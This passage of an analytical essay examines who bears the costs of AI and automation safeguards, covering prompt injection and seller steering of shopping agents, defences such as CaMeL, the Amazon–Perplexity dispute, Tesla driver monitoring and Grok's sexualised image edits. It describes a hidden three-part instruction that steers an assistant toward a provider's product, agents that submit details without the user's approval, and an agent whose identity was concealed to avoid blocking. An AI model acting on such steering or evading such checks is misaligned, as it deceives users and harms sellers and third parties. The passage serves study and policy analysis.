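An ordinary form did more damage than the injected reviews, reducing overall success by 14 points compared with 8. When the booking form had two extra fields that the service didn't need, marked "recommended", the share of episodes in which an agent sent an unnecessary detail rose from 2.4% to 58%. A business that wants more of its customers' data may therefore be able to get it by adding fields to a form, without attacking their agents.

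### When a seller steers the assistant

Attack and salesmanship are even harder to tell apart in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, an October 2026 study by Wang, Wang and colleagues. In the study, a provider such as a hotel or software company wants a personal assistant to recommend its product. The provider can write only the material about that product. It knows nothing about the user, has no access to the assistant and cannot change the facts in the product's public record.

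The assistant does know the user, and the attack exploits this. The provider's hidden text tells any assistant that reads it to do three things:

- keep the product at the centre of the comparison;
- connect the product's real features to whatever the assistant knows about its user;
- offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist.

The assistant then fills in the details. It might point out that a hotel is near the clinic where the user has an appointment, even though the hotel has no information about the appointment. The user's data stays private, but the assistant uses it for the provider's benefit.

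The researchers used GPT-5 as the assistant and six models as simulated users. They compared the hidden instructions with neutral text across 144 combinations of task, user and difficulty in each of three test environments. In a third of the combinations, the provider's product was worse than its rivals on quality and cost. The hidden instructions raised the share of users who chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. Correctly matching the product to the user mattered more than adding detail to the recommendation. In longer conversations, the provider's aim could still influence the assistant's replies after the user objected.

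Real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, so these figures don't predict how many would buy. The more useful finding is that an assistant can tell the user only true things and leave the final choice to them, while its recommendation still serves an outside party. A shopper would have trouble telling this apart from good advice. Sellers can also try to win over agents with open advertising, and an operator can give its own assistant a sales goal, but in this study neither the user nor the assistant's owner knew that the recommendation served someone else.

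### What the defences cost, and who pays

The most direct defence is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. A simple way to do this is to filter what the agent sees. Liu tested a filter that removed promotional labels, banners, reviews and optional form fields, and separately a checklist that reminded the agent of its duties. Neither raised success by more than 9 points on the two models tested. The filter also deprives users of real reviews and honest sellers of the benefit of good ones.

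*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, a system with a more thorough separation. One model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. A second model reads the untrusted pages but can't take any actions. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks forbidden transfers, such as sending the user's address to an unknown recipient. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens (units of text). Users therefore have more errands fail, and whoever buys the computing pays more. CaMeL still can't stop a fake review from influencing an agent whose task is to buy whatever has the best reviews.

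Limited permissions cap the damage a successful attack can do. A user can give the agent a card with a $100 limit, block its access to their email, let it visit only certain shops and withhold data it could leak, such as a passport number. These limits cost little money, but the user has to set them up and will sometimes find that the agent can't finish a job. The developer loses out too, since a restricted agent is a less impressive product than one that handles everything.

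Confirming each purchase takes the user's attention. In Liu's benchmark, a simple rule-based agent that asked permission at every step succeeded every time but asked 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. Another rule-based agent also succeeded every time and asked no unnecessary questions, so safety doesn't have to mean constant interruption, at least in a test where the rules are known in advance. The language models didn't consistently succeed or avoid unnecessary questions. In 22% of episodes across all 17 models, the agent submitted a detail without asking, even though the user had asked to approve it first. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 2.44 unnecessary questions per task and still failed to ask a third of the necessary ones.

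People who face many such questions tend to stop reading them. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that only 17% of participants in a study of Android phones paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests were presumably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Auto-approval removes the protection that prompts offer, though experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

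Approving an agent's requests without checking them can be sensible. If a shopper's agent asks for approval 1,000 times a year and each request takes ten seconds to check properly, checking them all takes almost three hours. If one of those requests hides a bad purchase of $50, the shopper saves about $18 for each hour of checking, and many people would rather have the hour. If the agent asked only 50 times, and the bad purchase was among those 50, the shopper could save the same $50 with about eight minutes of checking. The shopper's calculation leaves out other people's losses, such as those of a seller whose sale goes to a cheat.

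Asking the user to confirm a purchase also doesn't stop the provider-steering attack, because the user's approval is what the provider wants. And once the user clicks "approve", the developer can argue that the user accepted the purchase and should bear the loss. A company could therefore add confirmation prompts to strengthen its legal position, even if they do little for security.

### Comet and Amazon's block

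All these defences assume that the website lets the agent in. Comet, a web browser from the AI start-up Perplexity, includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop for the user. According to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025), Amazon had asked Perplexity to stop using its agents in the store about a year earlier. Perplexity agreed, but resumed using them when it released Comet.

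When a browser requests a page, it normally sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active and so allow Amazon to block it. Amazon found a way to identify and block the Assistant anyway. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string to get around the block.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and in its complaint compared the company to a trespasser who uses code instead of a lockpick, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar Californian law. It had a helpful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal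 appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out a company called Power Ventures even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before.

On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney applied it and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. She reasoned that the Assistant had the user's permission but not Amazon's, though she had indicated at the hearing that it was a close call. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

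### Whose computer made the request

The appeal turned on the route that the data takes:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer requests a page, and Amazon's server sends it to that computer.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
5. The browser carries them out, which sends the next request from the user's computer to Amazon.

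On 4 August 2026 three judges lifted Chesney's order because Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. Smith (2026) wrote in the panel's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that access means entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so without authorisation, and the Assistant is a tool rather than a person. The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers.

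Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions belong to Perplexity. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple counting as a visitor to the shop's website. The court found that no earlier case matched perfectly, and it accepted that the Assistant does more than passively collect data. But the CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so courts read its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

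The ruling depends on which machine contacted Amazon, but responsibility might seem to depend on who decided what to click, and Perplexity's servers make many of those decisions. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, raised this objection in a brief supporting Amazon. *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (MLex, 2026) summarises its argument that the panel overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and left great uncertainty about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions. The court left open a different result if new evidence showed that Perplexity controlled the Assistant closely enough to enter Amazon's servers through it.

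The decision is also narrow because it concerns a temporary order, not the final outcome, and interprets only the two anti-hacking laws. Claims based on contract or negligence remain open, and the court confirms in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its own customers through its terms of service. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that agents which don't route their traffic through the user's computer face greater legal risk.

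That gives developers a legal reason to run agents inside the user's browser, which may not be the safest place. The browser may be logged in to the user's email and bank, so an injected instruction could reach more accounts and data than on an isolated machine in a data centre. The court had no reason to consider this risk, since Amazon's customers were not asking it for protection from reviews containing injected instructions.

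### From hacking law to contract law

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for powerful and potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court rejected the request on 10 September 2026.

On 20 September Amazon then began blocking Muse, a personal agent that Meta had just launched, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that was contradicted by data from its own servers. The block and the complaint both rely on contract law rather than hacking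 law.

A shopper has accepted Amazon's terms, so if the shopper is the one who accesses the site, the shopper may also be the one who breaches the contract. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman writes that if websites put up more contractual barriers, people could run into serious legal trouble simply because they hadn't checked whether each site allowed their software. Website owners do need the power to keep out hostile traffic, but Goldman expects them to claim more of it than they need. Perplexity's victory on the anti-hacking laws could therefore leave its customers more exposed to legal claims than before.

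### Security or advertising

Amazon's security argument is plausible in general. StakeBench shows that strangers can hijack shopping agents, and a hijacked agent could cancel orders or buy unwanted goods in Amazon's store. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta's launch announcement said Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because they are kept in secure storage and the agent can use them without reading them.

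The evidence about Comet itself was thin. Only one of the risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since dealt with them. The Ninth Circuit called Amazon's case on this point weak. It was also unimpressed by Amazon's concern that the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option.

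Perplexity blames advertising, writing in a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025) that Amazon cared more about showing people adverts and sponsored results than about making shopping easier. Amazon disputes this and says the Assistant would degrade the shopping experience, according to FindLaw. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If agents did a tenth of the shopping behind that revenue and advertisers paid nothing to reach them, Amazon would lose almost $7 billion a year.

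Adverts may well have little influence on shopping agents. In Liu's tests, putting a sponsored option at the top with the label "best match for you" changed the agents' choices only slightly. Liu notes that similar cues had much larger effects in another benchmark, so advertisers may yet find a way to influence agents. Until they do, an agent that picks the cheapest suitable product is good for the shopper but bad for a retailer that sells the top position on the page.

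One way to tell Amazon's motives apart is to ask whether it would admit a safe agent that openly identified itself. Amazon's public statement asks outside agents not only to be open but also to respect a business's decision "whether or not to participate", as it says food delivery apps should with restaurants. Amazon asked Perplexity and Meta to remove its store from their agents entirely. It also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has talked about partnerships with outside agents. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that the company plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

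Amazon's wish to control the customer relationship explains this pattern better than security does, because it explains why Amazon would refuse even a safe agent. The security concern may still be real. Amazon has to deal with fraud and complaints in its store, and its staff spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Perplexity caused some of that work by not disclosing the Assistant. It had its own commercial reason for secrecy, since Amazon would block an agent it could identify.

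### Proving which agent is at the door

Any program can send any user-agent string, so the string doesn't prove who sent it. Several proposals would replace it with cryptographic proof. In one of them, Web Bot Auth, the company behind an agent creates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the secret key. The signature covers the address of the site and an expiry time, so a thief can't reuse it on another site or after it expires. The site uses the published key to check that the signature was made with the secret key.

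This is hard for an agent like Comet's because its requests leave from the user's computer, and a secret key copied onto millions of computers wouldn't stay secret. Perplexity's servers could sign each request instead, but this would slow the agent down and involve Perplexity more closely in every visit. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, a court might see that involvement as a sign of control.

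A valid signature proves whose agent is visiting, but not that the user wanted the purchase or that the agent hasn't picked up a hidden instruction from an earlier page. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, records what the user wants in "mandates", which the user signs to authorise a particular purchase or set limits such as a maximum price. The shop and the payment company can then check the order against the mandate. But if users sign mandates out of habit, the mandates protect them no better than any other prompt.

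Signatures would help a site fight fraud. It could admit agents from companies it knows, slow down anonymous bots, stop criminals from impersonating a respectable agent and trace a run of bad orders to the company responsible. But it could use the same check to block Perplexity's agents, charge Meta a fee or show higher prices to any agent that competes with its own. If honest companies expect their agents to be blocked when they sign but allowed to buy when they don't, they have a reason not to sign, and the site cannot tell their agents from those of criminals.

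Two measures could weaken this link between safety and exclusion. An anonymous credential could let an agent prove that an independent body had tested it and that it was keeping to a limit on requests, without revealing which company made it. The site would find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad order, unless the independent body could reveal the company's name after a proven fraud. Alternatively, a law could require large shops to admit any identified agent that meets a published security standard, which would give owners a reason both to identify their agents and to meet the standard. Such a law would affect Amazon both as a shop and as the owner of an agent, because it has been testing a feature called Buy For Me, which buys goods for its customers from other companies' websites.

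## Driver monitoring: the user who wants to switch off the safeguard

A partly automated car can steer, accelerate and brake by itself for long stretches, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. A driver monitoring system checks that the driver is doing this. Some drivers would rather not be monitored, whereas both shoppers and the company behind a shopping agent want to keep hijackers out.

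Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), Ford's BlueCruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist are all Level 2 (partial automation) systems, despite what some of the names suggest. The driver remains responsible for spotting hazards, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a 2026 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but can't make rules. At 70 miles per hour, a driver who looks down for three seconds travels more than 90 metres without watching the road. Reliable software makes drivers less attentive, because after 200 miles with nothing to do they stop expecting trouble.

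### How a car judges attention

The older method uses a torque sensor in the steering system to measure the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. If the sensor detects no force for a while, the car shows a reminder, then sounds alarms, and may finally slow down and switch the automation off. The sensor is cheap, but it doesn't measure whether the driver is watching the road, which is the real concern. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a message. The sensor may also fail to detect a hand that rests very still.

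A cabin camera measures attention more directly. Software finds the driver's face and eyes in the image, estimates where the driver is looking, and starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road. It can also detect drooping eyelids or a phone. It can't detect whether a driver who is facing forward is thinking about the traffic. It also has to film the driver.

### Comfort, sales and other people's risk

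Drivers buy driver-assistance systems for comfort, and every reminder to watch the road reduces that comfort. Drivers also want to arrive safely, so monitoring partly serves their interests. But a glance at a phone is useful now and almost always harmless, so a driver can easily learn to treat the warnings as a nuisance, much as users of AI agents approve prompts by habit. Passengers, cyclists and people in other cars bear part of the crash risk and get none of the convenience.

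The carmaker is both developer and operator here. A car that keeps telling drivers to pay attention is harder to sell than one that seems to drive itself, and strict monitoring also weakens the advertising. Before the fatal crash in the Benavides case, described below, Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". But a carmaker that monitors too weakly may face lawsuits, recalls and bad publicity. How much it spends on monitoring should depend on how likely those are.

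### What drivers learn in a month

The best evidence on how drivers adapt comes from two studies by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes both studies.

In one study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only through the torque sensor. The volunteers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. They usually responded within about three seconds. In 72 cases they were too slow and the warnings escalated. Sixteen of those cases, 12 of them involving the same driver, ended in a lockout, which switches Autopilot off for the rest of the trip.

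Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Recordings from the cars showed that drivers had learned to satisfy the system while paying less attention to the road. Around each warning, they spent more time than at first looking away from the road, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel. A maker that looked only at escalations might wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

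In the other study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Volvo updated the software during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. Two groups grew more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the newest attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

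Both studies were small, and neither measured crashes. The researchers also recruited the Volvo groups differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether the new reminders helped. But the volunteers knew researchers were recording them, which would normally make people behave better.

Other drivers defeat the monitoring deliberately, and at least one company has sold a product for doing so. In June 2018 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, ordered a company to stop selling a "nag reduction device" for Teslas. NHTSA's *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018) explains that the agency regulates accessories as motor vehicle equipment, which gave it authority over the seller. That authority doesn't cover drivers who improvise at home, so the carmaker has to build the defence into the car.

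### Two million cars and an optional fix

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 and reviewed roughly 1,000 crashes. It found that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its ease of use and strong steering made drivers more likely to trust it. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" was misleading. It began presenting its concerns to Tesla in October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), and on 12 December Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars, nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States.

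Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update over the internet. The update was meant to add more prominent warnings, extra checks when drivers used automatic steering away from motorways or near traffic lights, and, according to the filing quoted by Teslarati, "eventual suspension" for drivers who repeatedly failed to take responsibility. By January 2026, almost 99% of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a trip to a garage rarely reach that rate.

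In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the update had worked. It had counted at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, though 20 crashes among two million cars is weak evidence about the crash rate. NHTSA's own tests provide stronger evidence. With the cabin camera obscured, the agency could find no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The agency also objected that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it, as ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports. An optional setting can help drivers who want to stay alert, but the drivers whose misuse of Autopilot led to the recall can leave it off.

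In 2026 Tesla still formally requires drivers to be "fully attentive" and keep their hands on the wheel. But its newer FSD software monitors drivers mainly by camera and lets them take their hands off the wheel for long periods. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote in December 2025 that the latest version would allow texting, depending on the surrounding traffic, although most American states ban texting while driving.

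In September 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government what it was doing about 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) says he also asked whether NHTSA had evaluated how well Tesla's safeguards work when the camera can't see the driver properly, a weakness the agency had tested two years earlier. Videos that people choose to post can't show how common sleeping is, and some may be staged. NHTSA has two other open investigations into FSD, but they concern how the software drives, including in poor visibility.

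### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla argues that its systems save lives even though some people misuse them. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 702,000 miles for American drivers overall. On those figures, Autopilot is about nine times safer.

The two numbers cover different sets of crashes. Tesla's mostly includes crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, and NHTSA noted in 2024 that only about 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag. If the national average covers all police-reported crashes, correcting for this alone reduces the advantage from nine times to about 1.6 times. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road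 type and drivers' ages and found that the apparent benefit of Autopilot largely disappeared. Drivers also take over when conditions look difficult, so the hardest miles tend to count as human driving.

None of this proves that Autopilot is dangerous. The Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued in March 2026 that hands-free systems add convenience but not safety, since their users tend to watch the road less. She and Tesla could both be partly right, since the same software can prevent some crashes and cause others.

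A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Set the crash risk of ordinary driving at 1. Suppose that automation with an attentive driver has a risk of 0.7, and automation with an inattentive driver a risk of 3. If drivers are inattentive for a share *q* of the time, the overall risk is

0.7 × (1 − *q*) + 3 × *q*,

which stays below 1 only if *q* is less than about 13%. At 10% inattention the car is slightly safer than ordinary driving, with a risk of 0.93. At 20% it is more dangerous, with a risk of 1.16. The inputs are invented, but on any similar numbers, good monitoring decides whether the product helps or harms.

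### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

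The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence before the trial. In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 lockouts for inattention, many of them less than ten minutes apart. He had already been locked out once on the day of the crash and was one warning away from another lockout. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot. Tesla told drivers in its manual to use automatic steering only on motorways and similar roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but the car did not warn him about any of them.

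Tesla also has strong arguments. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that he could have avoided the crash by looking up. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot.

In August 2025, in the first federal jury verdict on a fatal Autopilot crash, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled separately.

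The victims were bystanders with no say in how the car drove, which gave them a stronger claim against Tesla than its customers usually have. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, and in most American states a driver who was mostly to blame would collect nothing under the same division of fault, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Lawsuits may be the only way to make the company pay for bystanders' losses.

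Punitive damages give Tesla a stronger financial reason to prevent crashes. They raise what it owes in this case from a third of the loss to about 1.9 times the whole loss, which helps make up for the many cases in which Tesla pays nothing because nobody sues or the plaintiff loses. If one in five similar crashes led to such a verdict and Tesla paid nothing for the other four, it would bear about 38% of the losses on average, close to the share at which the owner in the first section's example buys the fix.

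Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla's appeal. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the judgment reversed or, failing that, punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The cap would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

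The main argument for Tesla is that liability on this scale will discourage makers from adding safety technology at all. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for lacking three features: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera that monitors the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber says that none of these was standard in 2019 and that extra features can create new dangers, such as a car braking for something that isn't there. That is a fair objection to the braking system but not to the camera. The first two features were rare in 2019, but General Motors had offered both since 2017 in Super Cruise, a hands-free system for Cadillacs, so Tesla could have built them. The court has to decide the harder question of whether Florida law required Tesla to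 do so.

### Designing for a driver who may not cooperate

A gentle reminder would be enough if every driver cooperated with monitoring. A maker that expects some drivers to resist has to make several other choices, each of which burdens honest drivers in some way.

The first design choice is what to measure. About half the warnings in the IIHS study of Teslas went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. That is about one unwarranted warning every six miles, or every six minutes at motorway speed, although some of these drivers may have been looking elsewhere, which the sensor couldn't detect. The torque sensor therefore annoyed drivers who were following the rules, while also missing people who weren't. A camera can reduce both kinds of error, and it lets a maker offer hands-free driving in exchange for monitoring the driver's eyes. General Motors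 adopted one without any law requiring it, probably because the camera made the product more comfortable as well as safer.

A lockout that lasts a few minutes is a weak penalty for a careless driver, and McGee's 23 lockouts show how little it can achieve. A suspension that carries over from trip to trip is harder to ignore. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that the later recall's suspension rule would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. But a long suspension is also a heavier penalty for an attentive driver whose face the camera misreads, and a family that shares a car may lose the feature because of one member. Suspension can also reduce safety at the moment it takes effect, because it leaves all the driving to somebody who has just shown that they aren't paying attention. A careful design would slow the car and bring it to a safe stop if the driver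 doesn't respond, and impose the suspension afterwards.

The check has to run inside the car, because a warning that depended on a distant server would fail in a tunnel, and constant video uploads would be expensive and intrusive. The safeguard is therefore on a machine in the adversary's possession, unlike a chatbot's filters, which run where the user can't touch them. To compensate, the maker can block the automation from starting when the camera has no clear view of the driver, and require signed software so that an owner can't simply install a version without the check. The maker can also keep the record of suspensions on its own servers.

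### Cameras at Ford and rules in Europe

A camera alone doesn't ensure that drivers pay attention. The NTSB's 2026 report covers two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustangs running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving and monitors the driver with a camera, but the board concluded that the monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction", according to Collision Repair Mag. Alcohol was also an issue in the investigation. Homendy said the crashes would have happened even with Ford's updated version, Shepardson of Reuters reported. Ford replied that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that the company would take the recommendations seriously.

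Weak driver monitoring is common across the industry, although Tesla's rules have drawn the most attention. In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and judged 11 poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. None was rated good. One would expect this where makers compete on comfort and the law sets no minimum. The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB has asked for one.

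Europe has minimum rules. Under the European Union's General Safety Regulation, every new car sold since July 2026 must have a system that warns distracted drivers, whether or not the car can steer itself. Above 50 km/h, the system must warn drivers after they have looked away for about three and a half seconds. United Nations Regulation 171 covers partial automation. It requires the car to check the driver's eyes as well as their hands, to escalate its warnings, and to withhold the automation for the rest of the trip after serious or repeated inattention. Common rules remove part of the commercial problem, since no maker can win customers by warning drivers less than the law requires. But they don't specify how well a system must resist a driver determined to defeat it, and a car that meets the timing rules in a test may still fail to detect much of the distraction that occurs on the road.

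### Who may see the recordings

A camera pointed at the driver can also record passengers, arguments and phone calls. Tesla says cabin images stay in the car unless the owner agrees to share data. Drivers largely have to take Tesla's word for this, and they have some reason to be wary. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system, although the images it described came mostly from outward-facing cameras.

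The monitoring needs very little of this material. To time a glance, the software has to track where the driver is looking and has looked over the past few seconds, and it can then discard the pictures. The EU regulation requires roughly that. Makers must design the warning systems to keep only the data they need, delete it immediately after processing and never give it to third parties. It took a law to give drivers this protection from makers, as well as from insurers and employers.

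Deleting data can make a fatal crash harder to investigate. Investigators want to know whether the driver was looking at the road and what warnings the car gave, and the maker may prefer that they don't find out. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had no such crash data, but an outside researcher recovered it. The judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, according to Electrek. A year later, a Tesla crossed the central reservation of a New Jersey road and killed a man in another vehicle. Tesla's report to the government confirmed that driver assistance was on, but the company had the details redacted (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the driver, the software or something else was at fault.

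The car could encrypt and store the camera footage from the last half-minute before a serious crash and erase everything else. A court or an accident investigator would hold the key, rather than the maker. The driver would have privacy on every ordinary trip, and the victim's family wouldn't have to ask the company they were suing for the footage. The NTSB has called for crash data recording requirements, but a maker has little reason to install a recorder voluntarily when its data could help someone sue the company.

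## Grok's image editing: when owner and user both gain and a third person is harmed

An image editor can turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual picture without their consent. The user gets the picture they asked for and the editor's owner gets more use of its product, while the person depicted is harmed. Partly automated cars also endanger people who don't use them, but a careless driver may die in the same crash, whereas someone who requests a sexual picture of a stranger usually risks very little.

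The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned the social network X at the time. (Musk's SpaceX has since bought xAI.) Grok answers users publicly from its own account on X. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photos. Two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and users flooded Grok with requests to undress women, and sometimes children.

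Tools for making such pictures already existed, but they took more effort. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that a user previously had to find a tool, upload a photo, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a single reply under a woman's photo replaced all these steps, and her followers could see the result.

### Counting the pictures

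Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). The table compares their estimate of how many of these images were sexual with two other estimates. One is from *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The other is from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

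| Estimate by | Pictures posted | Number examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised pictures of men, women or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 pictures and scaled the result up to the 4.6 million it believed Grok had made. The sampling error in its 65% figure is less than one percentage point either way. The definition of "sexual" affects the figure far more, because CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear.

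CCDH also found 101 sexualised pictures in its sample that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000. This estimate is less precise because the count is so small, and the sample is consistent with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty.

None of these estimates measured consent. Some people asked Grok to alter their own photos, and some pictures may not have shown a real person. But *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, reports that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post. In a later sample by Fontana and colleagues, Grok made a sexualised picture on request in 1,526 conversations, and the user claimed to be the person in the picture in only 57 of them.

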